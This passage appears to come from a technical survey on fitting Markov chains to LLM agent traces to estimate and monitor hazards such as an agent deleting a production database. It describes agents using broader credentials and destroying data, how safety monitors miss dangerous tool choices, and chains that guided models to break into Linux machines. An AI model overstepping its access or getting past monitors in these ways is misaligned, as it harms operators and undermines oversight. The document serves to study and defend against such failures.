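The most direct way to define the states is for an expert to choose predicates, which are labels like *approved* and *deleted*. For the database agent, these might be "the last call returned an error", "the engineer has approved a deletion" and "the agent holds a token for production". Dantas and colleagues mention similar facts, such as whether personal data has been exposed or a budget exceeded. Each combination of truth values is one state, so $n$ predicates define at most $2^n$ states, and the expert removes impossible combinations.

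Expert predicates tie the states to the hazard and take little code. Wang and Wei needed about 200 lines of Python for household tasks and 250 for driving. But the method depends on the expert thinking of the right facts beforehand. Without a predicate for which environments a token could reach, the moment before the PocketOS deletion would have looked like any other credential error.

The expert also has to include every way a run can end. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) describe each moment of a run by the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. They use twelve rules to map the 60 combinations to five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated", and estimate a chain over these levels from 285 traces of Claude Sonnet doing simulated office and programming tasks. They conclude that every agent left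 unsupervised will eventually violate safety, but that conclusion comes from the chain having no state for finishing the job safely, which makes every run in it reach "violated" with probability 1. Removing "Finished" from the hand-worked chain would also raise its hazard probability from 1/91 to 1. In the *SafetyDrift* data, 171 of the 357 traces ended without a violation.

Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor used the probability of a violation within a few steps, with a separate Markov chain for each of four task categories. It caught 94.7% of the violating runs in the test set and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe ones. However, the risk levels may have added little information beyond the task category. Violations occurred in all of the communication traces and 80% of the data-handling traces, but in only 3% to 4% of the debugging and system administration traces. Across the whole dataset,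 a rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task, regardless of what the agent did, would catch 97% of violations with false alarms on 12% of safe runs.

### States from decision trees

A program can also choose the predicates from the logs. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a decision tree built to predict the agent's next tool call. The program generates candidate tests from the recorded variables, such as "more than 3 files written" or "tests passed". It splits the recorded moments using the test that most reduces uncertainty about the next call, then repeats this on each group until no test reduces it enough. The final groups are the abstract states.

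Entropy, $H = -\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a$, measures uncertainty about the next call, where $p_a$ is the share of moments followed by call $a$. If the database agent's next call is a query in half of the recorded moments and a question to the engineer in the other half, the entropy is 1 bit. Testing whether the last call returned a credential error might split the moments into two equal groups, with 90% questions in one and 90% queries in the other. Each group has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the test reduces entropy by 0.53 bits. A test that left both groups evenly mixed would not reduce it at all.

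This saves the expert some work, although in the prototype a developer still selects which variables to record. The tree separates moments by what the agent does next, not by how dangerous they are, which is a drawback for hazard analysis. An agent about to run a query with a staging token may be put in the same state as one using a production token, because the next call is the same. Koohestani and colleagues mention in an appendix that the tree could instead predict whether the rest of the run violates the safety property. That would separate the two cases, but only if the logs contained enough violations to learn from.

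### States from clustering or a language model

The simplest automatic abstraction uses the last action as the state. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez et al., 2026) applied it to twelve public datasets of agent runs and got between 7 and 43 states for each. With so few states, each one has plenty of data. On five of the datasets, the paper measured how well different models predicted the agent's next action, in bits of surprise per step. Using the last action reduced the surprise to 0.93 bits, from 2.44 for a model that ignored the state. RPNI, an older algorithm that kept hundreds to tens of thousands of states, did worse than both at 3.40 bits, because most of its states occurred too rarely in the data to estimate their probabilities.

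To remove noise, Cho and colleagues drop any move that occurred only once in the logs, unless it is the only move out of its state. This would be a bad idea when modeling hazards, because if a company's agent had deleted production once, the model would probably omit that deletion.

Clustering algorithms group similar steps and can compare more than the action's name. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) clusters steps by features such as tool type and error code. *Divergent Paths* (2026) clusters pairs of actions and results that recur across runs. Its algorithm leaves steps that fit no cluster as noise, and an unusual step just before a hazard seems likely to be among them. Clustering can also group steps with very different consequences, since the commands that delete a staging table and a production table may differ by one word.

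A language model can also group steps by meaning. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the logs of an agent that tries to break into computers, and asked it to propose categories for the actions and results. It then merged categories that meant the same thing and labelled every step. For example, when the agent listed the commands it could run with administrator rights and found one it could abuse, the language model labelled the result "exploitable sudo", after the Linux command that grants those rights.

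ATLAS derives the model's states from the labelled runs using an algorithm called Alergia, which arranges the runs in a tree and merges branches that continue in statistically similar ways. Two steps with the same label stay separate if what follows them differs enough. A chain for the database agent could therefore have one state for a first credential error and another for a fifth, without anyone defining them separately. Alergia can only detect such a difference if both situations occur often in the logs, so it probably wouldn't help with errors that lead to deletion once in a thousand runs.

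There is little direct evidence on which approach works best. Cho and colleagues reimplemented ProbGuard with the last action in place of expert predicates and used it to predict which runs would fail at their task. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, which is 0.5 for guessing. ProbGuard scored 0.53 to 0.72 on five datasets, even with the best of 20 settings for each, and their own method scored 0.70 to 0.94. They attribute the gap partly to ProbGuard having too few visits to each state, but their own method also has one state per action. The gap more likely comes from the extra information their method used, such as message lengths and error rates, and from training a classifier directly on which runs had failed. The comparison suggests that a chain of tool names alone is a weak predictor. It doesn't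 measure how much expert predicates would have added, because nobody had written any for those datasets.

### ProbGuard in a simulated household

Wang and Wei's ProbGuard (ASE 2026) is the fullest application of the pipeline so far. They tested it on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, as the agent. They ran the unmonitored agent 30 times on each task, mapped the traces to states with expert predicates, and fitted a smoothed Markov chain.

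After every step, the monitor checks the chain's probability that the rest of the run will stay safe, and intervenes if it is below a threshold. Because a PRISM query took 430 milliseconds on average, the monitor looks up this probability in a table computed beforehand for every state. In halting mode, the monitor ends the run. In re-prompting mode, it adds a warning to the agent's prompt that gives the rule at risk, the current state and the dangerous move the chain predicts, and the agent plans again.

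| Monitor | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halting | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halting | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halting | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halting | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Re-prompting | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

These figures come from running the monitored agent and counting outcomes, so they don't depend on the chain being accurate. Re-prompting gave the best trade-off, with 65% fewer unsafe runs and 20% fewer completed tasks. The experiment lacks a control in which the agent gets a general safety reminder at random moments or at every step. Without one, it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the chain's predictions and how much from reminding a small model to be careful.

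Halting gives a cleaner test of the predictions, because a monitor that stopped runs at random before they started would reduce unsafe runs and completed tasks by the same proportion. At a threshold of 0.9, unsafe runs fell by 94% and completed tasks by 82%. At 0.5, unsafe runs fell by 47% and completed tasks by 31%. The chain therefore distinguishes unsafe runs from harmless ones, but not very sharply.

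Under the strictest setting, almost nine runs in ten were neither completed nor unsafe, and the result about raw counts suggests why. Apart from the effect of smoothing, the chain's probability of staying safe from the starting state is close to the share of safe training runs. If more than about a tenth of the training runs for a task were unsafe, a monitor with a threshold of 0.9 will stop the agent before it does anything. This probably happened on many tasks, since the average unsafe rate was 40%.

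That rate also made 30 traces per task informative, because about 12 of them would have been unsafe on average. For a hazard that occurs once in a thousand runs, 30 traces have a 3% chance of containing at least one example, and the monitor's predictions would depend almost entirely on the smoothing constant. Wang and Wei acknowledge that 30 is far fewer than their formal guarantee requires. The method also needs repeated runs of the same task, which a household robot may have but a database agent that handles a new request each time does not.

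### ProbGuard in driving

Wang and Wei also applied ProbGuard to Apollo, an autonomous driving system that uses neural networks and hand-written rules but no language model. They learned a chain from 30 simulated drives in each of seven scenarios that led to a collision or a broken traffic law, such as failing to stop at a red light. They then measured the time from when the predicted safety first fell below the threshold to the violation, and how often the monitor raised an alarm on safe drives from six scenarios.

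| Threshold | Warning time across the seven scenarios | False alarms on safe drives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

Only the lowest threshold is usable. At 0.7, the monitor raised an alarm on every safe drive, so its 38.66-second warning does not help distinguish unsafe drives from safe ones. At 0.3, it raised no false alarms but gave less than a second of warning in three of the seven scenarios. The shortest warning was 0.01 seconds, which is less than the 0.1 seconds a single check takes.

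Wang and Wei attribute the false alarms mainly to the strict thresholds and partly to estimation error. Another likely cause is that they trained the chains on scenarios chosen for producing violations. Such chains will tend to overestimate the danger of an ordinary drive, just as a chain trained on a test suite full of credential mismatches would overestimate the database agent's deletion rate.

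An analyst who wants a hazard probability needs runs with a predicted safety of 0.7 to stay safe 70% of the time. Wang and Wei describe their probabilities as well calibrated, and give the example of a left turn in which the collision risk rises from 47% to 57% when another vehicle has priority. The increase is plausible, but they don't compare the predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. Their results support using the chain as a warning signal, which only has to rank dangerous moments above safe ones, but don't show that the probabilities are accurate.

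### AgentGuard and TriCEGAR

In *AgentGuard*, Koohestani (2025) proposed updating the model while the agent works. The developer lists the states, actions and properties in a configuration file and adds a logging call to the agent's code. A background process counts the logged transitions, rebuilds an MDP from them and regularly sends it to Storm, which can trigger an alert if a probability crosses a limit. Koohestani illustrated this with RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs, using states such as "understand the bug" and "try to fix the bug". The prototype shows that the parts can be connected, but Koohestani did not measure whether the probabilities were right or whether the alerts prevented anything, and left automatic state abstraction to future work.

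The follow-up, TriCEGAR, uses decision trees to build that missing abstraction. Koohestani and colleagues tested it on synthetic traces of random file reads and writes, 1,000 of them normal and 1,000 with planted anomalies, such as extreme lengths or an unusual ratio of reads to writes. None of the traces involved hazards. TriCEGAR detected both unusual lengths and unusual ratios, but with many false positives for the ratios. Koohestani and colleagues give no rates for either, and they suspect that some abstract states were too broad.

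Koohestani and colleagues planned to fix this with counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), which gives TriCEGAR its name. When the model checker finds a path that violates a property, the program would search the logs for the same path. If no recorded run supports it, the path may exist only because the abstraction merged moments that should be separate, and the program would split the state responsible. This is promising for hazard analysis because it would add detail where checking the property requires it. But they had not built the refinement step, so the experiment tested only the initial tree.

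Using an MDP also affects what the computed probabilities mean. TriCEGAR assigns probabilities to the results of tool calls but not to the agent's choice of tool. The prototype computes the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure. Both calculations assume that the agent always picks the best tool. Suppose the database agent can respond to an error either by asking the engineer, which is safe, or by using a broader token, which sometimes leads to deletion. The lowest probability of deletion is zero, however often the real agent uses the token, so an alert based on it would never go off. A safety analyst needs the highest probability of failure, or a Markov chain that includes the agent's actual choices.

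The anomaly detector can also miss dangerous tool choices. It multiplies the probabilities of each call's result, given the tool the agent chose, and flags runs with an unusually low product. If the agent had used a dangerous tool only once before in the same state, a second use with the same result would count as perfectly normal, because that result followed every recorded use of the tool in that state.

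### ATLAS and the break-in agent

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used the most realistic agent in this group, HackingBuddyGPT, which tries to gain full control of a Linux computer from an ordinary user account. They ran it with the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash 20 times on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable machines, with at most 20 turns per run, and learned one Markov chain for each machine.

The chains described how the agent breaks in. In the chain for one machine, once the agent had found administrator rights it could abuse, it used them immediately in 30% of cases and otherwise kept exploring first. For another machine, the researchers reduced a chain of 57 states to 7 by keeping only the shortest routes to success, which made it clear that the decisive step was reading the command history.

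They also used the chains to guide weaker models on the same machines. At each turn, a program tracked the attack's position in the chain and suggested one next action. With this help, a model with 14 billion parameters gained full control in 23 of 60 attempts, compared with 1 of 60 without it. A smaller model improved from 3 successes to 17, but succeeded only once when given a fixed list of the most common successful steps instead.

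Lopez-Miguel and colleagues proposed probabilistic model checking and runtime monitoring as future uses but tried neither. "Success" in these chains is the hazard a safety analyst cares about, so its probability would be easy to calculate. But the 20 runs already give the overall break-in rate, and the probabilities of success from intermediate states would be rough. Twenty runs of at most 20 turns give at most 400 steps, or about seven for each state in the 57-state chain. A probability estimated from seven observations can have a standard error as high as 0.19.

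## When the finite model gives the right answer

A fitted chain can give the wrong hazard probability because the analyst had too few traces, or because the abstraction merged points in the workflow that should be separate states. More traces help only with the first problem. Wang and Wei acknowledge that the formal guarantee for their monitor, ProbGuard, covers error from limited sampling but not from an inadequate abstraction.

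The hand-worked chain from the last section shows what a bad merge does. Its logs contained 100 visits to Error. Suppose the analyst rereads them and finds two kinds of error:

| Kind of error | Visits | then Work | then the same error | then Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query time-out | 80 | 72 | 8 | 0 |
| Credential mismatch | 20 | 16 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose also that these frequencies are the agent's true probabilities, so there is no sampling error. A chain with a separate state for each kind of error gives the same deletion probability for a whole run as before, 1/91 or 1.1%. But it gives a probability of 12.1% just after a mismatch and 1.1% just after a time-out, while the merged chain gives 3.3% after either. A monitor that relied on the merged chain would therefore underestimate the probability of deletion almost fourfold just after a mismatch, when a warning is most useful.

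The merged chain also wrongly predicts the effects of changes to the system. Suppose the company buys a faster server that never times out. In the merged chain, the probability of moving from Work to Error falls from 0.10 to 0.02, and the deletion probability drops to 0.22%. In the detailed chain, the deletion probability stays at 1.1%, because time-outs always sent the agent back to work.

### Lumpability and bisimulation

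Merging does no harm if the chain is lumpable, which means that any two states in the same group have the same total probability of moving into each group. For states $s$ and $s'$ in one group, and for every group $H$,

$$\sum_{u \in H} P(s,u) = \sum_{u \in H} P(s',u)$$

The sequence of groups is then a Markov chain, and it gives the same reachability probabilities as the detailed chain, with or without a horizon.

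Only the totals have to match. Suppose the logs distinguish time-outs on reading a table from time-outs on writing to one:

| From | to Work | to read time-out | to write time-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read time-out | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Write time-out | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The two states have different rows, but both return to Work with probability 0.90 and move to some time-out with probability 0.10, so the analyst can safely merge them. Time-outs can't be safely merged with credential mismatches, because a time-out moves to Deleted with probability 0 and a credential mismatch does so with probability 0.10.

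Bisimulation also requires merged states to have the same labels, so a state in which the engineer has approved the deletion can't be merged with one in which the engineer hasn't. *On Abstraction of Probabilistic Systems*, a survey by Dehnert, Gebler and colleagues, describes bisimulation as one of the most popular ways to shrink a probabilistic model. A program can find the groups automatically if it has the detailed chain. It starts with one group for each set of labels, splits any group whose members have different total probabilities of moving into some group, and repeats until no group needs splitting.

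No such chain is available for a language-model agent, and two transcripts with different wording will almost never give exactly the same probabilities for the next action. Exact lumpability is therefore unlikely, and the analyst has to ask how much error small differences in these probabilities cause.

### Merging states that are nearly alike

Small differences at each step can add up to a large difference over a run. For example, an agent might keep working with probability 0.998 at each step, delete production with probability 0.001 and finish safely with probability 0.001. It would then delete production in half of its runs. A model that puts the deletion probability at 0.0005 per step and the finishing probability at 0.0015 has a total error of only 0.001 per step, but it predicts deletion in a quarter of runs.

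Bazille, Genest and colleagues (2020), in *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains*, give a limit on this amplification. Take all the states from which the hazard is still possible. From each of them, work out the probability that the run leaves this set within $\ell$ steps, either by reaching the hazard or by reaching a state from which it can no longer happen. The lowest of these probabilities is the conditioning, $c$. If two chains allow the same moves, and the probabilities out of any state differ by at most $\eta$ in total, their hazard probabilities differ by less than

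$$\frac{\ell\,\eta}{c}$$

For the agent above, $\ell = 1$, $\eta = 0.001$ and $c = 0.002$, so the bound is 0.5, twice the actual difference. Bazille and colleagues use an example of the same form to show that the bound is close to the best possible.

The same bound works for approximate merging, since small changes to a nearly lumpable chain make it exactly lumpable. In the hand-worked chain, a run leaves Work and Error within two steps with probability at least 0.198, so the bound on the error is about ten times the total difference between merged states. That difference would have to be below about 0.0001 to guarantee a deletion probability within 0.001 of the truth. A few hundred logged runs are too few to confirm such close agreement.

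Another approach, described by Dehnert and colleagues, keeps the differences in the model as intervals. Each move between merged states gets the lowest and highest probability found among their members. If the analyst merges time-outs with mismatches, the move from Error to Deleted gets the interval from 0 to 0.10, and the move back to Work gets 0.80 to 0.90. Solving the chain at both extremes puts the deletion probability for a whole run between 0 and 5.3%. The model checker then reports that "at most 10%" is true, "at least 6%" is false, and "at most 1%" is unknown. This range is less misleading than a single figure of 1.1%, but the intervals have to contain the true probability for every transcript in the group, and logs only give estimates for the kinds of transcript that have occurred.

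### Refining the model where it matters

Counterexample-guided refinement starts from a coarse model and splits states only when the answer depends on it. Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang, in *Probabilistic CEGAR*, worked out a version for programs with random choices:

1. Merge the program's states according to a few predicates, and compute the worst-case hazard probability in the merged model.
2. If this is within the permitted limit, stop, because the original program is within the limit too.
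3. Otherwise, collect paths to the hazard until their combined probability exceeds the limit. One path is rarely enough, because the limit applies to a total.
4. Use a logic solver to find out which of these paths the original program can follow. If the feasible ones exceed the limit together, the violation is real.
5. If the feasible paths can't reach the limit, the violation came from the merging. Derive a new predicate from an infeasible path, split the states with it, and start again.

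Suppose the database agent is allowed to delete production in at most 2% of runs. The interval model's worst case of 5.3% exceeds this limit, but only because it treats every error as a credential mismatch. Splitting Error by kind brings the answer back to 1.1%, and the check passes.

The solver needs a written version of the original program, but nobody can write a language model's choice of action as a formula the solver could handle. TriCEGAR's planned substitute is to search the logs for the path. This looks dangerous for rare hazards, because a path that occurs once in 10,000 runs will probably be missing from 3,000 traces, and TriCEGAR would then misclassify a real hazard as a side effect of the merging.

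### A chain that fits and then fails

A wrong abstraction can be hard to notice because the chain may fit its training data very well. Suppose that in half of its runs, the database agent misreads the task at the start and mistakes production tables for test tables. In these confused runs, it deletes production records with probability 0.02 at each step, and in the other runs it never does. The logs contain no sign of the confusion, so a single abstract state, Work, covers both kinds of run. For simplicity, assume that every run continues until the agent deletes production records or reaches its 50-step limit.

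The true probability of a deletion within 50 steps is $0.5 \times (1 - 0.98^{50})$, or 0.318. A run lasts 40.9 steps on average, so with plenty of data the analyst will find $0.318/40.9$, or about 0.0078 deletions per step. The fitted chain uses this value at every step:

| Horizon | Fitted chain | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.075 | 0.091 |
| 50 steps | 0.323 | 0.318 |
| 100 steps | 0.542 | 0.434 |
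| 500 steps | 0.980 | 0.500 |

The chain's estimate is almost exactly right at 50 steps but wrong by a factor of two at 500. The true probability can never exceed one half, because half of the runs are harmless however long they last, and the chain cannot represent this. After 50 steps without a deletion, the probability that a run is confused has fallen from 0.5 to 0.27, and the risk of a deletion at the next step is 0.0053. After 200 such steps the risk is about 0.0003, but the chain's estimate is still 0.0078.

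The good fit at 50 steps isn't evidence for the chain, because the analyst chose the deletion rate to match those runs. More 50-step runs would only estimate the 0.0078 more precisely.

In this example the chain overestimates the risk, but it can just as easily underestimate it. If the risk is 0.001 per step for the first 50 steps and 0.01 afterwards, perhaps because the transcript has filled up with failed attempts, a chain fitted on 50-step runs predicts a 0.39 probability of deletion within 500 steps, when the true probability is 0.99.

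### Testing a fitted chain

*Measuring the Unmeasurable*, the April 2026 paper that clusters steps by tool type and error code, also proposes tests for whether the resulting chain is adequate. Its software, TraceToChain, accepts a chain only if the chain passes two of these tests.

The first-passage test checks whether the chain correctly predicts the length of successful runs. The software uses the chain to compute the expected distribution of steps to success, then compares it with the distribution for successful runs in the logs. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and rejects the chain if a gap at least that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

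The Markov-order test asks whether the past matters beyond the present state. The software fits a second-order chain, in which the next state depends on the last two states. This chain can always fit at least as well, so the test uses the Akaike information criterion, which charges for extra parameters:

$$\Delta = -2(L_2 - L_1) + 2(k_2 - k_1)$$

Here $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the log-likelihoods of the ordinary and the second-order chain (how probable the logs are under each, on a logarithmic scale), and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the numbers of parameters in each. If $\Delta$ is negative, the extra memory improves the fit by more than the penalty for the added parameters, and the software rejects the ordinary chain.

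The two tests gave opposite results on 15 sets of traces simulated from a second-order process, for which an ordinary Markov chain is the wrong model. The first-passage test rejected the chain for none of the sets, and the order test rejected it for all of them, with $\Delta$ between −1,540 and −1,310. Very different processes can take equally long to finish, so matching run lengths is weak evidence that the chain gets the steps in between right. Both tests correctly accepted all 30 sets simulated from an ordinary Markov chain.

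The paper also reports a test of the whole procedure on held-out data. For each of seven agent designs, the researchers generated 400 traces, fitted a chain to half of them and predicted what fraction of the other half would succeed within a given number of steps. The predictions were never off by more than 0.053. But all the traces came from a Markov chain with some noise added, so the experiment shows that TraceToChain can recover a Markov chain where there is one. It doesn't show whether real agents behave like one, as the researchers acknowledge. They wanted to use public traces, but those lacked the step-by-step detail that the software needs.

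Neither test would easily detect the confused database agent. The last two states are nearly always both Work, so the order test has almost no differing histories to compare. The first-passage test could help if applied to the time until deletion, because confused runs delete records somewhat earlier than the chain predicts. But the largest gap between the predicted and actual distributions is about 0.076, and detecting a gap that small at statistical significance takes about 320 deletions, or about 1,000 runs.

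A few long runs would do better than the thousand short ones. The chain predicts that only 2% of runs will survive 500 steps, but half do. The analyst can make ten runs of up to 500 steps and reject the chain if two or more survive. This test has a 99% chance of detecting the error and about a 2% chance of rejecting a correct chain. It takes about 2,750 steps in total, compared with 41,000 for the short runs. Anyone who wants to use a chain for a longer horizon than its training data should probably start with this test.

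Repeating tasks can also expose a hidden factor. If the wording of the task causes the confusion, two runs of the same task will tend to have the same outcome. Both would stay free of deletions for 50 steps in 57% of tasks, compared with 47% if the runs were independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends this kind of comparison for success rates. A hundred tasks, each run twice, would be just about enough to detect the difference. The comparison won't reveal the hidden factor if the agent becomes confused at random in each run.

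The most direct way to check a merge is to split the visits to one abstract state by something in their history and compare what happened next. In the logs above, both deletions followed credential mismatches, which made up 20 of the 100 errors. If the kind of error made no difference, both deletions would follow credential mismatches with probability 0.038. However, an analyst who tries twenty ways of splitting the errors should expect about one result this striking by chance. Two deletions are too few for any test to establish whether the kind of error matters, so the analyst has to rely on knowing what a credential mismatch is.

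### How many traces a learned chain needs

If the abstraction is right, the chain still needs enough data. Bazille and colleagues calculate how much using PAC ("probably approximately correct") bounds, which guarantee that the learned chain's answer is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$. They assume that the system is a Markov chain and that the analyst knows its states but not its transition probabilities.

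Learning a chain for a single hazard takes no more runs than estimating its probability directly. If $\hat p$ is the share of runs that reach the hazard, the analyst can stop after $n$ complete runs once

$$n \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\left[\frac14 - \left(\left|\frac12 - \hat p\right| - \frac23\varepsilon\right)^2\right]$$

Near $\hat p = 0.5$, this is about as many runs as Hoeffding's bound requires, but for rare hazards it is far fewer. If no run reaches the hazard, about 4,900 runs are enough for a margin of 0.001 at 95% confidence, compared with 1.8 million under Hoeffding's bound.

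The proof depends on the fitted chain's hazard probability equaling the observed share of hazardous runs, so the guarantee holds for a whole run even if the abstraction is bad. The guarantee doesn't cover the hazard probability from an intermediate state, which is what a monitor looks up. The chain with the merged Error state reproduced the overall 1.1% exactly but gave the wrong probabilities for what follows a mismatch.

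Learning a chain that is accurate for many properties takes more data than learning one for a single property. Bazille and colleagues also give a bound that holds simultaneously for every property in computation tree logic (CTL), which resembles PCTL but has no numerical limits. To use it, the analyst must know which moves are possible, apply Laplace smoothing, and observe enough visits to every state. The required number of visits grows with the square of the amplification factor $\ell/c$ for the worst target in the chain. In one of their test systems, with 200 states and a margin of 0.1, learning a chain took 18,335 observed steps for one failure property and 79,823 for all CTL properties. In another, with nine components that could fail and be repaired, it took 1,386 steps for one property and 1,872,863 for all of them. The second number is so large because all nine components rarely fail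 together, and the program had to wait for enough visits to that state. An agent's most dangerous states are likely to be similarly rare.

Wang and Wei calculated how many traces these bounds require for ProbGuard, with a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence. The driving chains need 185 to 1,016 for the single safety property, and the household chains need 530 to 100,000 for the full set of CTL properties. They used 30 traces in both cases, to see whether the monitor would give useful warnings with little data. By Hoeffding's bound, 30 traces guarantee an estimate of a whole-run probability only to within about 0.25.

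They gave up on the full guarantee for driving because a car's abstract state stays the same from one tenth of a second to the next with probability above 99.9%, and some moves to other states have probabilities below one in 100,000. This puts the amplification factor between 10 million and 100 million, compared with at most 481 in the household chains. Even a factor of 481 seems to require more data than Wang and Wei report, since the formula would call for over 12 million visits to each state, or more than 100 visits in each of 100,000 traces.

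A margin of 0.1 is also far too wide to tell whether the database agent deletes the production database in one run in a hundred or one in a thousand.

### Adding memory or hidden states

When a test rejects the chain, the obvious remedy is to add more of the past to the state. For the database agent, adding a predicate for the kind of error fixes the problem completely, and a counter could distinguish a first error from a fifth. An analyst who doesn't know which part of the past matters can use the last two states as the new state, as in the second-order chain.

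This quickly increases the amount of data needed. Ten states become a hundred pairs, each with its own row of probabilities to estimate. In Cho and colleagues' comparison, the algorithm with the most states made the worst predictions. Adding memory also can't supply information missing from the logs. A chain for the confused agent that tracked the number of steps so far would correctly show the risk falling during the first 50 steps, but it would have no data for step 51.

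A hidden Markov model suits that agent better. It assumes that each run has an unrecorded state, here "confused" or "not confused", which affects what the analyst sees. The fitting program estimates how common each hidden state is and how the agent behaves in it. If it found the right values for the confused agent, it would predict a deletion probability of 0.50 at 500 steps. But the analyst would need several hundred 50-step runs before the data clearly favoured two hidden states over a single constant risk. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* lists hidden Markov models as a next step for cases where its tests reject the chain, but reports no results with them.

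Whichever model the analyst chooses, it is worth checking against held-out runs, as long as the check covers the numbers the model will be used for. Comparing the overall hazard rate is nearly pointless, because a chain fitted to complete runs matches it by construction. For a monitor, the analyst should collect all the held-out moments when the predicted risk was in a given range, for example 10% to 20%, and count how many of those runs later reached the hazard. For a prediction about the effect of better credentials or a faster server, the only convincing check is to make the change and run the agent again.

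### Giving the agent a smaller state

A developer can make the agent act on the abstraction instead of searching for an abstraction that matches the agent. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (November 2026), Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues replaced an agent's transcript with a short summary. After every step, an ordinary Python program updates the summary using the old summary, the last action and the new observation. The language model sees only the task and the updated summary. GPT-5.6 Luna, which ran the agent, also wrote and revised these programs in an evolutionary search that favoured short summaries and allowed task success to fall by at most 10% in relative terms.

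In a simulated household, the summary for a simple fetching task recorded the agent's location, the places it had searched, what it was holding and its phase of the task. Summaries shortened the language model's input by 71% on that task and by up to 57% on a set of science tasks. Across all ten kinds of task, the success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher with summaries than with the full transcript (confidence interval −1.8 to +5.3). The search didn't always find a compact summary. On a task with two objects, the summary shortened the input by only 7%, and on one of the science tasks it was longer than the transcript.

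This suggests that giving the database agent a fixed form instead of its transcript may reduce performance less than one would expect. As with the form, the policy becomes memoryless, but the environment's response can still depend on facts outside the summary. For example, a summary that omits which databases a token can reach doesn't determine what the next command will destroy. The summaries also contain lists and locations, so there may be far too many possible summaries for a small chain.

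Chittepu and colleagues judged a summary by task success and deliberately didn't require the agent to behave as it had before. Their result therefore isn't evidence that a chain over the summaries describes the original agent. It also gives no information about rare hazards, because an increase in deletions from one run in a thousand to one in a hundred would fall within their confidence interval. A developer who adopts such a summary has built a new agent and has to measure its hazard rate again.

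### Abstractions that are exact for the rules

Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Stateful CARS*, require less of an abstraction and can prove more about it. Their August paper is about sampling runs from a language model on the condition that each run obeys a set of rules, for example that an agent issues a refund only after checking who owns the order. They call an abstraction validity-preserving if any two histories with the same abstract state allow exactly the same continuations, though the probabilities of those continuations may differ.

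A program can check this one step at a time. Two histories in the same abstract state must both be finished or both unfinished. If they are finished, both must have obeyed the rules or both must have broken them. If they are unfinished, each possible action must take both to the same new abstract state. This is bisimulation without the probabilities, and it depends only on the rules and the environment, not on the language model.

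Shihab and colleagues verified the condition exhaustively for a customer-service workflow with five actions and at most six steps. When they removed one fact from the abstraction, whether the customer had been found to own the order, the sampler wrongly excluded every valid run. They also proved that if a bad merge excludes only 5% of the valid runs, weighted by probability, the resulting distribution differs from the correct one by exactly 5% in total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event.

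Their sampler still passes the full history to the language model, because histories in the same abstract state can lead to different action probabilities. As a result, the number of histories almost tripled with every step in a test with three actions. When the policy depended only on a small state, it grew linearly.

For the database agent, such an abstraction could track approvals, credentials and the environment each token reaches. It would correctly determine which actions break the rules after any history, and a developer could use it to block them. The developer would still have to run the agent to estimate how often it attempts those actions.

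## Rare hazards: importance sampling

If the database agent deletes production in one run in 10,000, estimating that probability to within 20% takes about a million ordinary runs. Importance sampling can reduce this number. The analyst runs a modified agent, called the proposal, that deletes production more often, and then weights each run to correct for the change.

### The estimator and its variance

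Write $P(\tau)$ for the probability that the original agent produces the trace $\tau$, and $Q(\tau)$ for the probability that the proposal does. Let $H(\tau)$ be 1 if the trace contains the hazard and 0 otherwise. The hazard probability $p$ is the total probability of all hazardous traces. Multiplying and dividing by $Q$ turns it into an average over the proposal's runs:

$$p = \sum_\tau P(\tau)\,H(\tau) = \sum_\tau Q(\tau)\,\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)}\,H(\tau)$$

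The analyst therefore draws $n$ runs from the proposal and computes

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(\tau_i)\,H(\tau_i), \qquad w(\tau) = \frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)}$$

This estimate is right on average if the proposal can produce every hazardous trace that the original agent can.

The toy chain from the first section, with its deletion probability of 1/210, makes a convenient test. A crude proposal might change only what happens after an error:

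| Move | Original | Crude proposal | Ideal proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| working to working | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| working to error | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| working to finished | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| error to working | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| error to finished | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0 |
| error to deleted | 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.70 |

Under the crude proposal, 19.8% of runs end in deletion, compared with 0.48% originally. A run that goes straight from its first error to deletion has weight 0.01/0.505, or about 0.02. A run that recovers from one error and deletes after the next has twice that weight, because the proposal halves the probability of recovering. If harmless runs count as zero, the average weight over all runs is 1/210, which is the original 0.48%.

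The variance of the estimate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{n}\left(E_Q\!\left[w^2 H\right] - p^2\right)$$

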